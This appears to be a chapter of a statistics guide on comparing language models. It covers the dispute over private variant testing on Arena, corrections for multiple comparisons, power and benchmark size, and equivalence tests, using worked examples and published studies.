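*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought this practice to wide attention in 2025. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. The team collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. They could not see the private scores, so they could not show how much Meta gained from choosing among its variants.

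They estimated the possible gain with a calculation. A rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If N variants are identical, the best score will exceed their true rating by roughly

6.3 × √(2 ln N)

This formula gives 17.7 points for 50 variants, but it somewhat overestimates the average when there are so few variants. The exact average for the largest of 50 normally distributed errors is 14 points, and for the largest of 27 it is 13.

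The study's larger figures come from variants that truly differ. In its main simulation, testing 20 variants produced a gain of about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper lists a gain of 100 points from testing 10 variants.

In its reply, Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to new ones. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the effect of luck (11 points against 14), but disagree about whether the larger figures measure a bias at all. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes Arena's case, objects that the simulation chose the spread between variants arbitrarily and mixed lucky scores with real differences in quality. It also argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to find the best variant.

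The objection's arithmetic is correct. In the study's own example, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant has 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 variants will be about 47 points above the average. True differences account for 91% of the variance in the scores, so about 43 of those points are real and about 4 are luck. The more the variants' true ratings differ, the less the choice depends on luck.

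But "real" here means real for Arena's voters, and the chosen variant may not be the one that users get, as happened with Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement reposted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version separately.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test on the live site, in which two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena is right, since the intervals extend about 21 points to either side, which gives the 17-point gap a p-value of about 0.27. But a developer can still gain places from this noise by submitting the same model twice. Two different variants of the larger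 Aya-Vision-32B finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

Yang and Chen asked how much evidence a published lead needs when the winner was picked from a family of undisclosed variants. Related models tend to fail on the same benchmark questions, so in their scenarios 27 variants were equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts. In a one-sided test, a single model needs a z of 1.64 to be significantly better than a given rival, while the best of 27 variants needs a z between 2.3 and 2.8.

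Arena gives less protection, because each variant is rated on its own battles. In a public file of 135,632 battles, the chance errors in the ratings of models from the same developer were almost uncorrelated, so 27 variants would count as nearly 27 separate attempts. The leader's margin over the second model had a z of 2.47, which is significant for a single attempt but not for the best of 27. However, both models came from the same developer, and nobody outside it knows how many variants it had tried.

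### Arena's policy since 2025

Private testing was already common when the dispute began. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. An earlier version of its rules, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let all developers test several variants before release, and LMArena denied favouring large developers.

In its reply, Arena promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for every model that it had tested anonymously before release. This covers more models than the promise did, but Arena requires only "enough" fresh votes and gives no number. The luck also fades more slowly if Arena keeps the old votes. If it pools 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new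 ones, half of the luck remains.

By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also required a developer that offers early public access on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the tested model. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. This addresses the confusion over Llama 4 more directly than the label does. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

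The study's two main demands were that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, for example three. Under its current policy, Arena does neither. Developers can still test several variants, subject only to the system's constraints, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Readers still can't tell whether a new model at the top of the list was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

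## Which correction for multiple comparisons suits which claim?

If someone names one pair of models before seeing any results, they can test it at the 5% level without a correction. In the invented matrix, B won 117 of its 200 battles against D, which gives a p-value of 0.016. That is reasonable evidence if B against D was the only planned comparison, but weaker if someone picked the cell after looking at all ten.

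A correction for multiple comparisons makes each test stricter to keep an error rate at a chosen level across a family of tests. The claim determines which tests belong to the family.

### From the claim to the family

If B is a new model and its developer wants to compare it with the other four, that takes four tests rather than the ten needed to compare every pair. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on a language model that interprets time series, specified ten comparisons between its model and others in advance, and all ten remained significant after correction.

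Some researchers correct for more tests than they show. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) shows seven comparisons with a base model on each benchmark, but corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems. The size of the family therefore doesn't depend on which systems perform best, but the test is stricter than seven planned comparisons would have needed.

People who read down a leaderboard of K models mostly compare the K − 1 pairs of neighbours. Correcting for only K − 1 tests assumes that these pairs were fixed beforehand, but which models are neighbours depends on the data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) declares "adjacent ranks" as a family of K − 1 before looking at the p-values, but the pairs in that family still depend on the data. The safe choice is to correct for all pairs, though this is somewhat strict because sorting puts close scores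 next to each other. For the invented models the choice makes no difference, because none of the four neighbouring pairs is significant even without a correction.

A correction over all pairs also remains valid when readers choose which cells to focus on after seeing the results. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains this for intervals around ranks. If each interval has a 95% chance of being right, that guarantee may not hold for intervals someone selects after seeing the ranking. It does hold for any selection if there is a 95% chance that all the intervals are right together.

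The claim that A is better than every other model needs no correction if A was chosen in advance, because it requires all four of A's tests to be significant. If one rival is in fact as good as A, the claim can be wrongly accepted only if the test against that rival gives a false positive, which has a probability of at most 5%. The requirement is still hard to meet, and A does not meet it here because its p-value against B is 0.26.

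A family of tests can also be too narrow for the way people read the results. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compares each pair of models in 18 combinations of task and prompt format, and corrects for those 18 tests within each pair. This suits claims about where two particular models differ, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false positive somewhere among the study's 25 pairs.

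### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, m. With ten pairs, a p-value has to be at or below 0.005 to count as significant. A cell with 200 battles then needs 120 wins, or 60%, instead of 114. Multiplying each p-value by m and comparing the product with 0.05 gives the same result, and software usually reports these "adjusted" p-values.

The method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give the short proof. Suppose the two models are truly equal in m₀ of the m pairs. Each of those pairs has a probability of at most 0.05/m of a false positive, and the probability that at least one event happens can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

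P(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × 0.05/m ≤ 0.05

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the guarantee holds whether the comparisons share all, some or none of their prompts. It also holds when only some of the models differ.

Bonferroni also gives confidence intervals that are valid together. Using 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96 widens the Wilson interval for A's win rate against B from 47%–61% to 44%–64%.

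### Holm

Sture Holm's 1979 improvement has the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cutoff and counts only the earlier ones as significant.

The table applies this to the ten invented pairs, using the normal approximation. It also gives the cutoffs for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, explained below.

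| Pair | P-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over E | < 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| B over E | < 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C over E | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| A over D | 0.0019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| B over D | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| A over C | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| D over E | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
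| C over D | 0.120 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| A over B | 0.258 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| B over C | 0.396 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep four of the six pairs that are significant without a correction: A over D, A over E, B over E, and C over E.

Holm's cutoffs can rise while keeping the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. If m₀ pairs are truly equal, then at least m₀ pairs are still left when the procedure first wrongly declares one of them different, because every pair before it was truly different. The cutoff is therefore at most 0.05/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ equal pairs has a p-value that low is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%.

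Bonferroni and Holm lead to different conclusions if B is the new model and the family has only four tests. B's p-value against D is above Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.0125 but just below Holm's second cutoff of 0.0167, so B is significantly better than D only under Holm. With the continuity correction, the p-value rises to 0.020, which is above both cutoffs.

Holm's adjusted p-values don't always show which pair has the strongest evidence, because pairs with different raw p-values can share an adjusted one. *evalci* applies the method to published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Of the 36 pairs, 33 were significant. The other three were neighbours with gaps of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points. They were not significant, and all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Holm multiplies the third-largest p-value by 3, the second-largest by 2 and the largest by 1,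 which could give a pair with weaker evidence a smaller adjusted value. To prevent this, the method works from the smallest raw p-value to the largest and replaces any adjusted value that is lower than an earlier one with the highest so far.

Those three results are very close to the significance threshold. The normal approximation gives unadjusted p-values of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, and a Holm-adjusted value of 0.052 for all three. *evalci* got a higher value from random permutations of the data. It also had to treat the models' results as independent, because only their total scores were public. If the models' results on the same question had a correlation of just 0.1, all three gaps would probably be significant.

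### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false positive. That may be too strict for someone who wants a list of likely differences and can accept a few mistakes. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also sorts the p-values, but the cutoff for the i-th smallest of m is 0.05 × i/m. The last pair whose p-value is at or below its cutoff counts as significant, as does every pair before it. In the invented example, this is the fifth pair, since its p-value of 0.016 is below its cutoff of 0.025, while the sixth p-value, 0.034, is above 0.030. The procedure therefore adds B over D to Holm's list.

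The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons on shared questions don't fully satisfy either condition. A lucky score for B lowers A − B and raises B − C, so the two differences are negatively correlated. A 2001 variant by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli works under any dependence, but divides each cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and B's win over D is again not significant.

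The false discovery rate also describes the list as a whole, not each entry. The entries with the largest p-values are the most likely to be wrong, and their cutoffs depend on how many easy comparisons the matrix contains. Suppose we add a sixth model, F, that loses almost every battle. The matrix now has 15 pairs, and the five with F are all highly significant. A over C moves from sixth to eleventh in the list, which raises its cutoff from 0.030 to 0.037, so its p-value of 0.034 becomes significant even though nothing about A or C has changed. Holm's results would stay the same, while Bonferroni's cutoff would fall to 0.0033.

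The procedure becomes lenient when most gaps are large, as in the accounting results of Benchek and colleagues. Of the 36 pairs, 34 were significant, and only the gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points failed. The cutoff for the 34th pair was 0.047, so the threshold for the weakest results was almost the same as the 0.05 that would apply without a correction.

### Tukey and Dunnett

Bonferroni and Holm don't account for how the tests are related, so they are a little too strict when all models answer the same questions. Tukey's test does account for this. Among five equal models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores stays below 2.73 standard errors of a difference in 95% of repetitions. The other nine gaps can't be larger than this one, so using 2.73 as the cutoff for every pair gives a family-wise error rate of exactly 5%.

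The gain over Bonferroni is small. Bonferroni's cutoff is 2.81 for five models, and for 20 models the two cutoffs are 3.54 and 3.65.

Tukey's test is exact only if the design is balanced and the errors are independent and have equal variance. With clustered questions or missing answers it is approximate, and Mandujano Reyes advises Holm or Bonferroni if the guarantee has to be exact. The test also doesn't suit a win-rate matrix in which each pair of models has its own prompts. The ten tests are then independent, and Tukey's cutoff of 2.73 would give a family-wise error rate of about 6%.

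Charles Dunnett's 1955 test corrects for multiple comparisons when a claim compares one model with each of the others. It accounts for the error in that model's score, which all the differences share. For one model against four others, the cutoff is 2.44 standard errors, compared with 2.50 for Bonferroni over the same four tests. Most of the reduction from the cutoff for all ten pairs comes from leaving out the six pairs that the claim doesn't involve.

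### Resampling the largest statistic

When the relation between the tests is complicated, researchers can estimate the cutoff from the data. On a benchmark with shared questions, the steps are:

1. Compute every pair's score difference and its standard error.
2. Draw questions at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' answers to a question together.
3. Recompute every difference, subtract the original difference, and divide by the standard error. This shows how far chance alone moves each result.
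4. Record the largest of these values across all pairs, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The value that 95% of the repetitions stay below is the cutoff for every pair.

Because the answers to each question stay together, the cutoff accounts for how the tests are related. Adding a model nearly identical to one already included barely raises the cutoff, whereas Bonferroni counts all of the new model's comparisons in full. The guarantee is approximate and improves with the number of questions. If the questions come in clusters, step 2 has to draw whole clusters.

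*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses a faster version of the bootstrap that multiplies each observation's contribution by a random number instead of redrawing the data. The resulting cutoff can cover any family of ranking claims. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also derives ranges of possible ranks from simultaneously valid pairwise intervals.

The practical benefit may be modest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested the methods on simulated data, and these are its results for pass/fail scores:

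| Method | Family-wise error rate | Power to find the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Largest statistic | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Largest statistic, stepwise | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The stepwise version removes the pairs it has already resolved and computes a new cutoff for the rest, as Holm does. Resampling came closer to the permitted 5% error rate but found the best model barely more often than Holm did. The low error rate for Benjamini–Hochberg isn't guaranteed, because the procedure controls the family-wise error rate only when all models are equal.

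### One test for all models at once

An omnibus test checks a single hypothesis, that all the models are equal. For models with shared questions, the usual version is a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It first removes the differences in difficulty between questions, then computes

F = (variation between the models' average scores) / (remaining variation)

A large F means the averages differ more than chance would explain. Mandujano Reyes compared this omnibus test with pairwise tests in a simulation of four equal models on 400 shared questions, repeated 2,000 times. The six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of the repetitions. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%, and the omnibus test gave a false positive in 5.2%.

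An omnibus test can show that some models differ, but not which ones. Squaring the z-values of the ten invented cells and adding them up gives 85.7. If all five models were equal, this sum would average 10 and exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time, so we can reject the hypothesis that they are all equal, but A and B could still be equally good.

A significant omnibus test doesn't make it safe to run uncorrected pairwise tests afterwards. Suppose four models are equal and a fifth is far worse. The fifth model will almost always make the omnibus test significant. Uncorrected tests on the six pairs of equal models then have about a 20% chance of producing at least one false positive on shared questions, and about 26% on separate prompts. Mandujano Reyes recommends an omnibus test followed by corrected pairwise tests, but the omnibus test is optional because Holm and Tukey control the error rate without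 it.

Mandujano Reyes's MMLU-Pro data on six small models illustrate the two stages. The omnibus test was significant, with a p-value of 0.0005, which rose to 0.013 when the analysis ignored which answers belonged to the same question. Five pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three still did with either Bonferroni or Holm.

One of those three was a lead of 3.8 points for Mistral-7B over Yi-6B. When Mandujano Reyes analysed the same data with a mixed-effects model, which treats subjects and questions as random draws, the p-value for this pair was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a case where the result depends on which of two defensible methods the analyst uses. With Holm's correction, the pair would have been significant under the mixed-effects model too, because the cutoff rises to 0.0038 after two significant pairs.

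### The case against routine correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that researchers should not routinely correct for multiple comparisons. Corrections prevent false positives but also cause researchers to miss real differences. In his view, correcting makes sense only if chance is the default explanation for everything in the data, an assumption that contradicts the basic premise of empirical research. He thought scientists should follow up surprising results and accept that some will turn out to be wrong.

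Part of Rothman's argument applies well to language models. Two different models are hardly ever exactly equal, so strictly speaking almost no pair can produce a false positive. But a test can still declare the wrong model better, and for two nearly equal models this happens in up to 2.5% of tests at the 5% level. Ten such pairs would produce an average of about 0.25 wrong claims, half the number of false positives from ten exactly equal pairs.

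*Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) answers several objections to correction. Bonferroni doesn't assume that the models in every pair are equally good, and without correction, just two equally matched pairs nearly double the chance of a false positive. The remedy for missed differences is more data, since a looser standard would also produce more false positives. Frane also rejects the common view that planned tests are exempt, because a plan to test ten pairs still has ten chances of a false positive. Correction is unnecessary only if the plan names a single pair, which leaves one test.

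Critics also object that the choice of family is arbitrary, because if ten tests in one paper count together, every test in a researcher's career could too. Frane replies that the choice is partly subjective, like the choice of sample size, but that some families are more sensible than others because readers usually care about the results of one investigation.

Pawitan and Sjölander give the example of a cancer study that measures ten outcomes, with a smallest p-value of 0.007. Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.07, so no outcome is significant. The same data would give a significant result if the researchers had named that outcome as their main interest in advance, or if a second team had asked for only that variable. Pawitan and Sjölander attribute this to two uses of the p-value. It needs no correction as a measure of the evidence in one dataset, but it does when used to limit how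 often decisions go wrong, and the right correction then depends on what the researcher intended to test.

For exploratory work, they suggest estimating the number of false findings by multiplying the largest p-value on the list by the number of tests. In the invented matrix, the largest p-value among the six uncorrected results is 0.034, so ten tests at that level would produce at most about 0.34 false positives on average. Most or all of the six are probably real. This estimate may be enough for a team choosing models for further testing. They add that the public tolerates false positives less well than scientists do. A leaderboard is closer to a public announcement than to a laboratory notebook, and most of its readers will not rerun the comparison, which is a good reason to correct the results presented as significant.

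### Shrinking the estimates

A different objection is that corrections widen the interval around each estimate when they should move the estimate itself. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009; journal version 2012), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose moving the estimates with a hierarchical model, which assumes that the true scores come from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. Each language model's score then moves toward the overall average, and scores with large standard errors move furthest.

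If every score has a standard error of σ and the true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the z-value for any two models becomes

z (hierarchical) = z (ordinary) / √(1 + σ²/τ²)

The amount of correction depends on how much the models' ratings differ relative to their standard error, not on how many pairs there are. If the spread of the true ratings (τ) equals the standard error (σ), an ordinary z has to reach 2.77 to count as significant, close to Bonferroni's 2.81 for ten pairs. If τ is half of σ, it has to reach 4.4. For the five invented models, the true ratings have a spread of about 51 Elo points and the Bradley–Terry ratings have standard errors of about 11, so a z of 2.00 would be enough.

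Gelman and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by simulating eight schools, which form 28 pairs, with true effects that differed little compared with the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of those differences had the right sign. When the true effects were twice as spread out, the share with the right sign rose to 86% for the ordinary tests and 96% for the hierarchical model.

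They also reanalysed a published matrix that used a Benjamini–Hochberg correction to compare US states' average mathematics scores pair by pair. More pairs counted as different under the hierarchical model, and they concluded that the classical method overcorrects when the true differences are large. But part of the increase arose because they counted a pair as different if one state came out ahead in 95% of the simulated draws, a one-sided standard that corresponds to a two-sided test at the 10% level.

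Gelman's 2016 blog post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, notes that its result assumes a correct prior distribution and a correct model of the data. A leaderboard with a few frontier models and a long tail of old ones doesn't resemble a single bell curve, so a hierarchical model that assumes one would pull an exceptional new model toward the average of much weaker ones. With only five models, the spread in their strength is also hard to estimate. Nor can the method account for variants that a developer tested and never published. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) reprints an earlier remark of Gelman's that "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

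### When the choice changes the conclusion

The correction matters only for pairs whose p-values lie between the strictest cutoff and 0.05. The table shows how many pairs are significant in each example:

| Comparison | Pairs | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five invented models | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Mandujano Reyes, six models on MMLU-Pro | 15 | 5 | probably 5 | 3 |
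| *evalci*, nine models on MMLU | 36 | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Benchek and colleagues, nine models on accounting | 36 | 34 | 34 | at most 31 |

The second row's Benjamini–Hochberg figure is an estimate from the published scores and the typical standard error. In the third row, all 36 unadjusted p-values are below 0.05, so all 36 comparisons remain significant at that level after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

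All the correction methods give the same result for most pairs, because large gaps have p-values near zero and small gaps are far from significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found the same pattern in 40 pairs from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It counted a pair as resolved if the benchmark had enough questions to detect the gap reliably. Applying Bonferroni did not change the result for any pair with a gap of less than 2 points or more than 15. Among the ten pairs with gaps of 2 to 5 points, it raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six.

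But the pairs whose significance depends on the correction are often the ones people care about most. In the accounting results, three gaps between neighbouring models were significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, with adjusted p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Their unadjusted p-values must have been at least 0.0089, well above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0014. One of the three is Claude Fable 5's 3.8-point lead over Muse Spark 1.1, so whether the benchmark has a statistically significant leader depends on the correction used.

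Larni and colleagues recommend reporting both Bonferroni results, for main claims, and Benjamini–Hochberg results, for exploration. Holm is better than Bonferroni for main claims because it has the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. Publishing the unadjusted p-values as well lets a reader with a narrower question, such as whether to replace model B with model A, apply the correction that fits it.

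## What does a non-significant difference mean?

With a Bonferroni or Holm correction, six of the ten pairs in the invented example show no significant difference. In one of these pairs, A won 54% of its 200 battles against B, with a 95% interval from 47% to 61%. The models could be equal, B could be slightly better, or A could be good enough to win 60% of battles. The pair is unresolved because the data don't establish that either model is better or that the two are equal.

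A p-value can't show that two models are equal, because it is calculated by assuming that they are. A high p-value means that the result would be unsurprising if the models were equal, but the same result may be just as unsurprising if they differ. With few enough battles, almost every pair is non-significant. If A had fought E only ten times and won seven, close to its actual rate of 69%, the p-value would have been 0.21.

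Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used 4,000 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 33 pairs of models. Only 23 pairs had a significant winner, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The pairs averaged 121 votes each, so a model needed a win rate of about 59% to be significantly better. The models in some of the other ten pairs may be equally good, but a model with a true win rate of 57% would also usually miss significance with that many votes.

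### How many battles a pair needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when one exists. If A's true win rate against B is 54%, the significance threshold for 200 battles is 0.83 standard errors above that rate, so the power is about 20%. The earlier figure of 22% came from counting whole battles instead of using the normal curve. About four out of five teams running this comparison would find no significant difference, even though A is better.

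Researchers usually aim for 80% power. For a true win rate p and a test at the 5% level, that takes

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

battles. The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and the 0.84 puts the average result far enough above it that 80% of results pass. For the Bonferroni level with ten pairs, 2.81 replaces 1.96.

| True win rate | Power with 200 battles | Battles for 80% power | Battles for 80% power, Bonferroni for ten pairs |
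|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 8% | 4,900 | 8,320 |
| 54% | 20% | 1,225 | 2,080 |
| 57% | 51% | 400 | 680 |
| 60% | 81% | 195 | 330 |
| 65% | 99% | 85 | 145 |

When a win rate is half as far from 50%, detecting the difference takes four times as many battles. Collecting 2,080 battles for each of the ten invented pairs would take 20,800 votes, about ten times the current total.

To estimate the number of battles needed for 90% power, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) divides 2.63 by the square of the win rate's distance from 50%, written as a fraction. For a win rate of 54%, this gives about 1,640 battles. Lee applied the same kind of calculation to Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. In half of these pairs, the better model won at least 82% of the time, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. In the closest tenth, it won about 58% of the time or less, which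 takes roughly 395 votes or more to detect. Choosing prompts cleverly often doesn't help. Lee proves that if all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of dividing the votes among them does much better than sampling them in proportion.

All these calculations require the true win rate, which is unknown. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 battles. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 battles implies that 731 battles are needed. But that pilot is compatible with true rates from 42% to 69%, and a rate of 69% would need fewer than 80 battles. It is safer to choose the smallest difference worth finding and plan enough battles to detect it.

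Computing power afterwards from the observed win rate is also pointless, because the p-value already determines the result. A p-value of 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, and a higher p-value gives less. The 20% power for A and B assumes that A's true win rate is 54%, so it is not evidence for that rate.

### Benchmarks that are too small

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined GLUE, a set of language tests that was then a standard benchmark. On SST-2, a GLUE test with 1,821 examples, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 point to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Papers that claimed a record on SST-2 reported an average improvement of 0.57 points over their baselines. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power. They suggested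 enlarging or retiring the smallest tests.

In a survey of human evaluations from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. With three raters per item and typical variation between raters, an evaluation with 100 items could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

When two models answer the same questions, the number needed for 80% power depends on how often they disagree:

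N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the true gap between their scores and d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², computed from the unrounded values. In the earlier example, A and B differed by 2 points and disagreed on 10% of the 1,000 shared questions. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 1,950 questions.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applies this formula to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which makes 40 comparisons. For each comparison, it computes the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size. The benchmark had too few questions in 11 comparisons, including all seven with gaps below 2 points. With a Bonferroni correction for all 40 comparisons, it had too few in 14. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B were one question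 apart out of 1,267, and detecting a gap that small would take about 2.4 million questions.

One of the seven pairs is Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with 10,042 questions. Gemma-7B got 295 questions right that Llama-3-8B got wrong, and the reverse happened on 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points in accuracy. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, while the exact binomial version gives 0.054. Both tests are valid, and they disagree about significance only because the result is so close to the 0.05 threshold. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as the benchmark has. If the true gap equals the observed one, a new set of 10,042 questions would give a significant result only about half the time.

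The study calls a pair "unresolved" if the benchmark has too few questions by this standard, which is stricter than the test for significance. A pair is resolved only if its z is at least 2.80 (p ≈ 0.005), so the HellaSwag pair can be significant under McNemar's test and still be far from resolved. The study acknowledges that, for a single pair, the required number of questions adds no information beyond the p-value. Benchmark designers can use it to see how many more questions they would have to write.

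The study also found that it is easy to underestimate the number of questions needed. Some calculators for separate question sets return a figure based on one model's variance. Multiplying that figure by one minus the correlation between the two models' results gives about half the correct number. For models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

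Detecting a difference can take far more questions when the questions are related. On MMLU-Pro, the fourth-ranked model beat the fifth by 6.6 points, and 433 independent questions would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap came largely from particular subjects. Treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters raises the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the 12,032 it contains.

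A benchmark can report its smallest detectable gap next to its scores. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how well systems route requests in twelve languages, does this for its 322 test items. At a 1% significance level, it can reliably detect gaps of at least 3.6 points among its top five systems, but the largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 items. If two systems disagree on a quarter of those, they would have to be 34 points apart for the gap to be reliably detected, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

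### Unresolved pairs do not chain

A non-significant difference does not mean that two models are equal. After Holm's correction, the difference between A and C is not significant (win rate 57.5%, p = 0.034), and neither is the difference between C and D (55.5%, p = 0.120). If both pairs were equal, A would also equal D, but A won 61% of its battles against D, which is significant under both Bonferroni and Holm (p = 0.0019).

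Non-significant differences can add up to a significant one. Suppose every difference on a benchmark has a standard error of 1 point, A leads C by 1.5 points, and C leads D by 1.5. Neither lead is significant, but A leads D by 3 points, which is significant.

None of the differences between the four neighbouring pairs in the invented matrix is significant. Someone who compares only neighbours could conclude that all five models are tied, even though A won 69% of its battles against E. The models can't be split into groups of equals either. C does not differ significantly from A, B or D, so it would have to share a group with both A and D, which clearly differ.

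### Comparing two cells

Without a correction, A's 57.5% win rate against C is significant, while B's 53% against C is not (p = 0.396). This doesn't show that A does better against C than B does, because each p-value compares one cell with 50%, not the two cells with each other. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern, 2006) describes the mistake of inferring a difference from results like these.

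The direct test divides the difference between two win rates by its own standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The two cells differ by 4.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is 5.0 points. This gives a z of 0.91 and a p-value of 0.36, so the data don't show that A does better against C than B does. The same test can be used to check whether the step from D to E is bigger than the step from C to D. The win rates for those steps, 56.0% and 55.5%, give a z of 0.10.

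The mistake also occurs when the p-values are far apart. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and consider the second strong evidence, yet the difference between the two estimates is only 1.1 times its standard error.

The formula assumes that the two cells use separate prompts. On a benchmark with shared questions, A's lead over C minus B's lead over C equals A's lead over B, so the cell for A and B already contains the direct test. Similarly, if a model beats B significantly on legal prompts but not on medical ones, its developer still has to test the difference between the two win rates before saying that the model's advantage is larger in law.

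### Testing for equivalence

A finite sample can show that the difference between two models is smaller than some margin, but not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin unless the data provide enough evidence against this.

With a margin of 5 points either side of 50%, showing equivalence requires rejecting both the hypothesis that A's true win rate is 45% or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. Each gets a one-sided test at the 5% level. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for A's win rate lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

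With 200 battles, the 90% interval around an even split extends 5.8 points to either side, from 44.2% to 55.8%. It is wider than the margin allows, so 200 battles can't establish equivalence whatever the result. The minimum is

n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 271

and that is enough only if the observed win rate is almost exactly 50%. For two equal models to pass 80% of the time, they need about 857 battles. If a team tests all ten pairs and lists those that pass, a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum from 271 to 664. A claim that every pair is equivalent needs no correction, because all the tests have to succeed.

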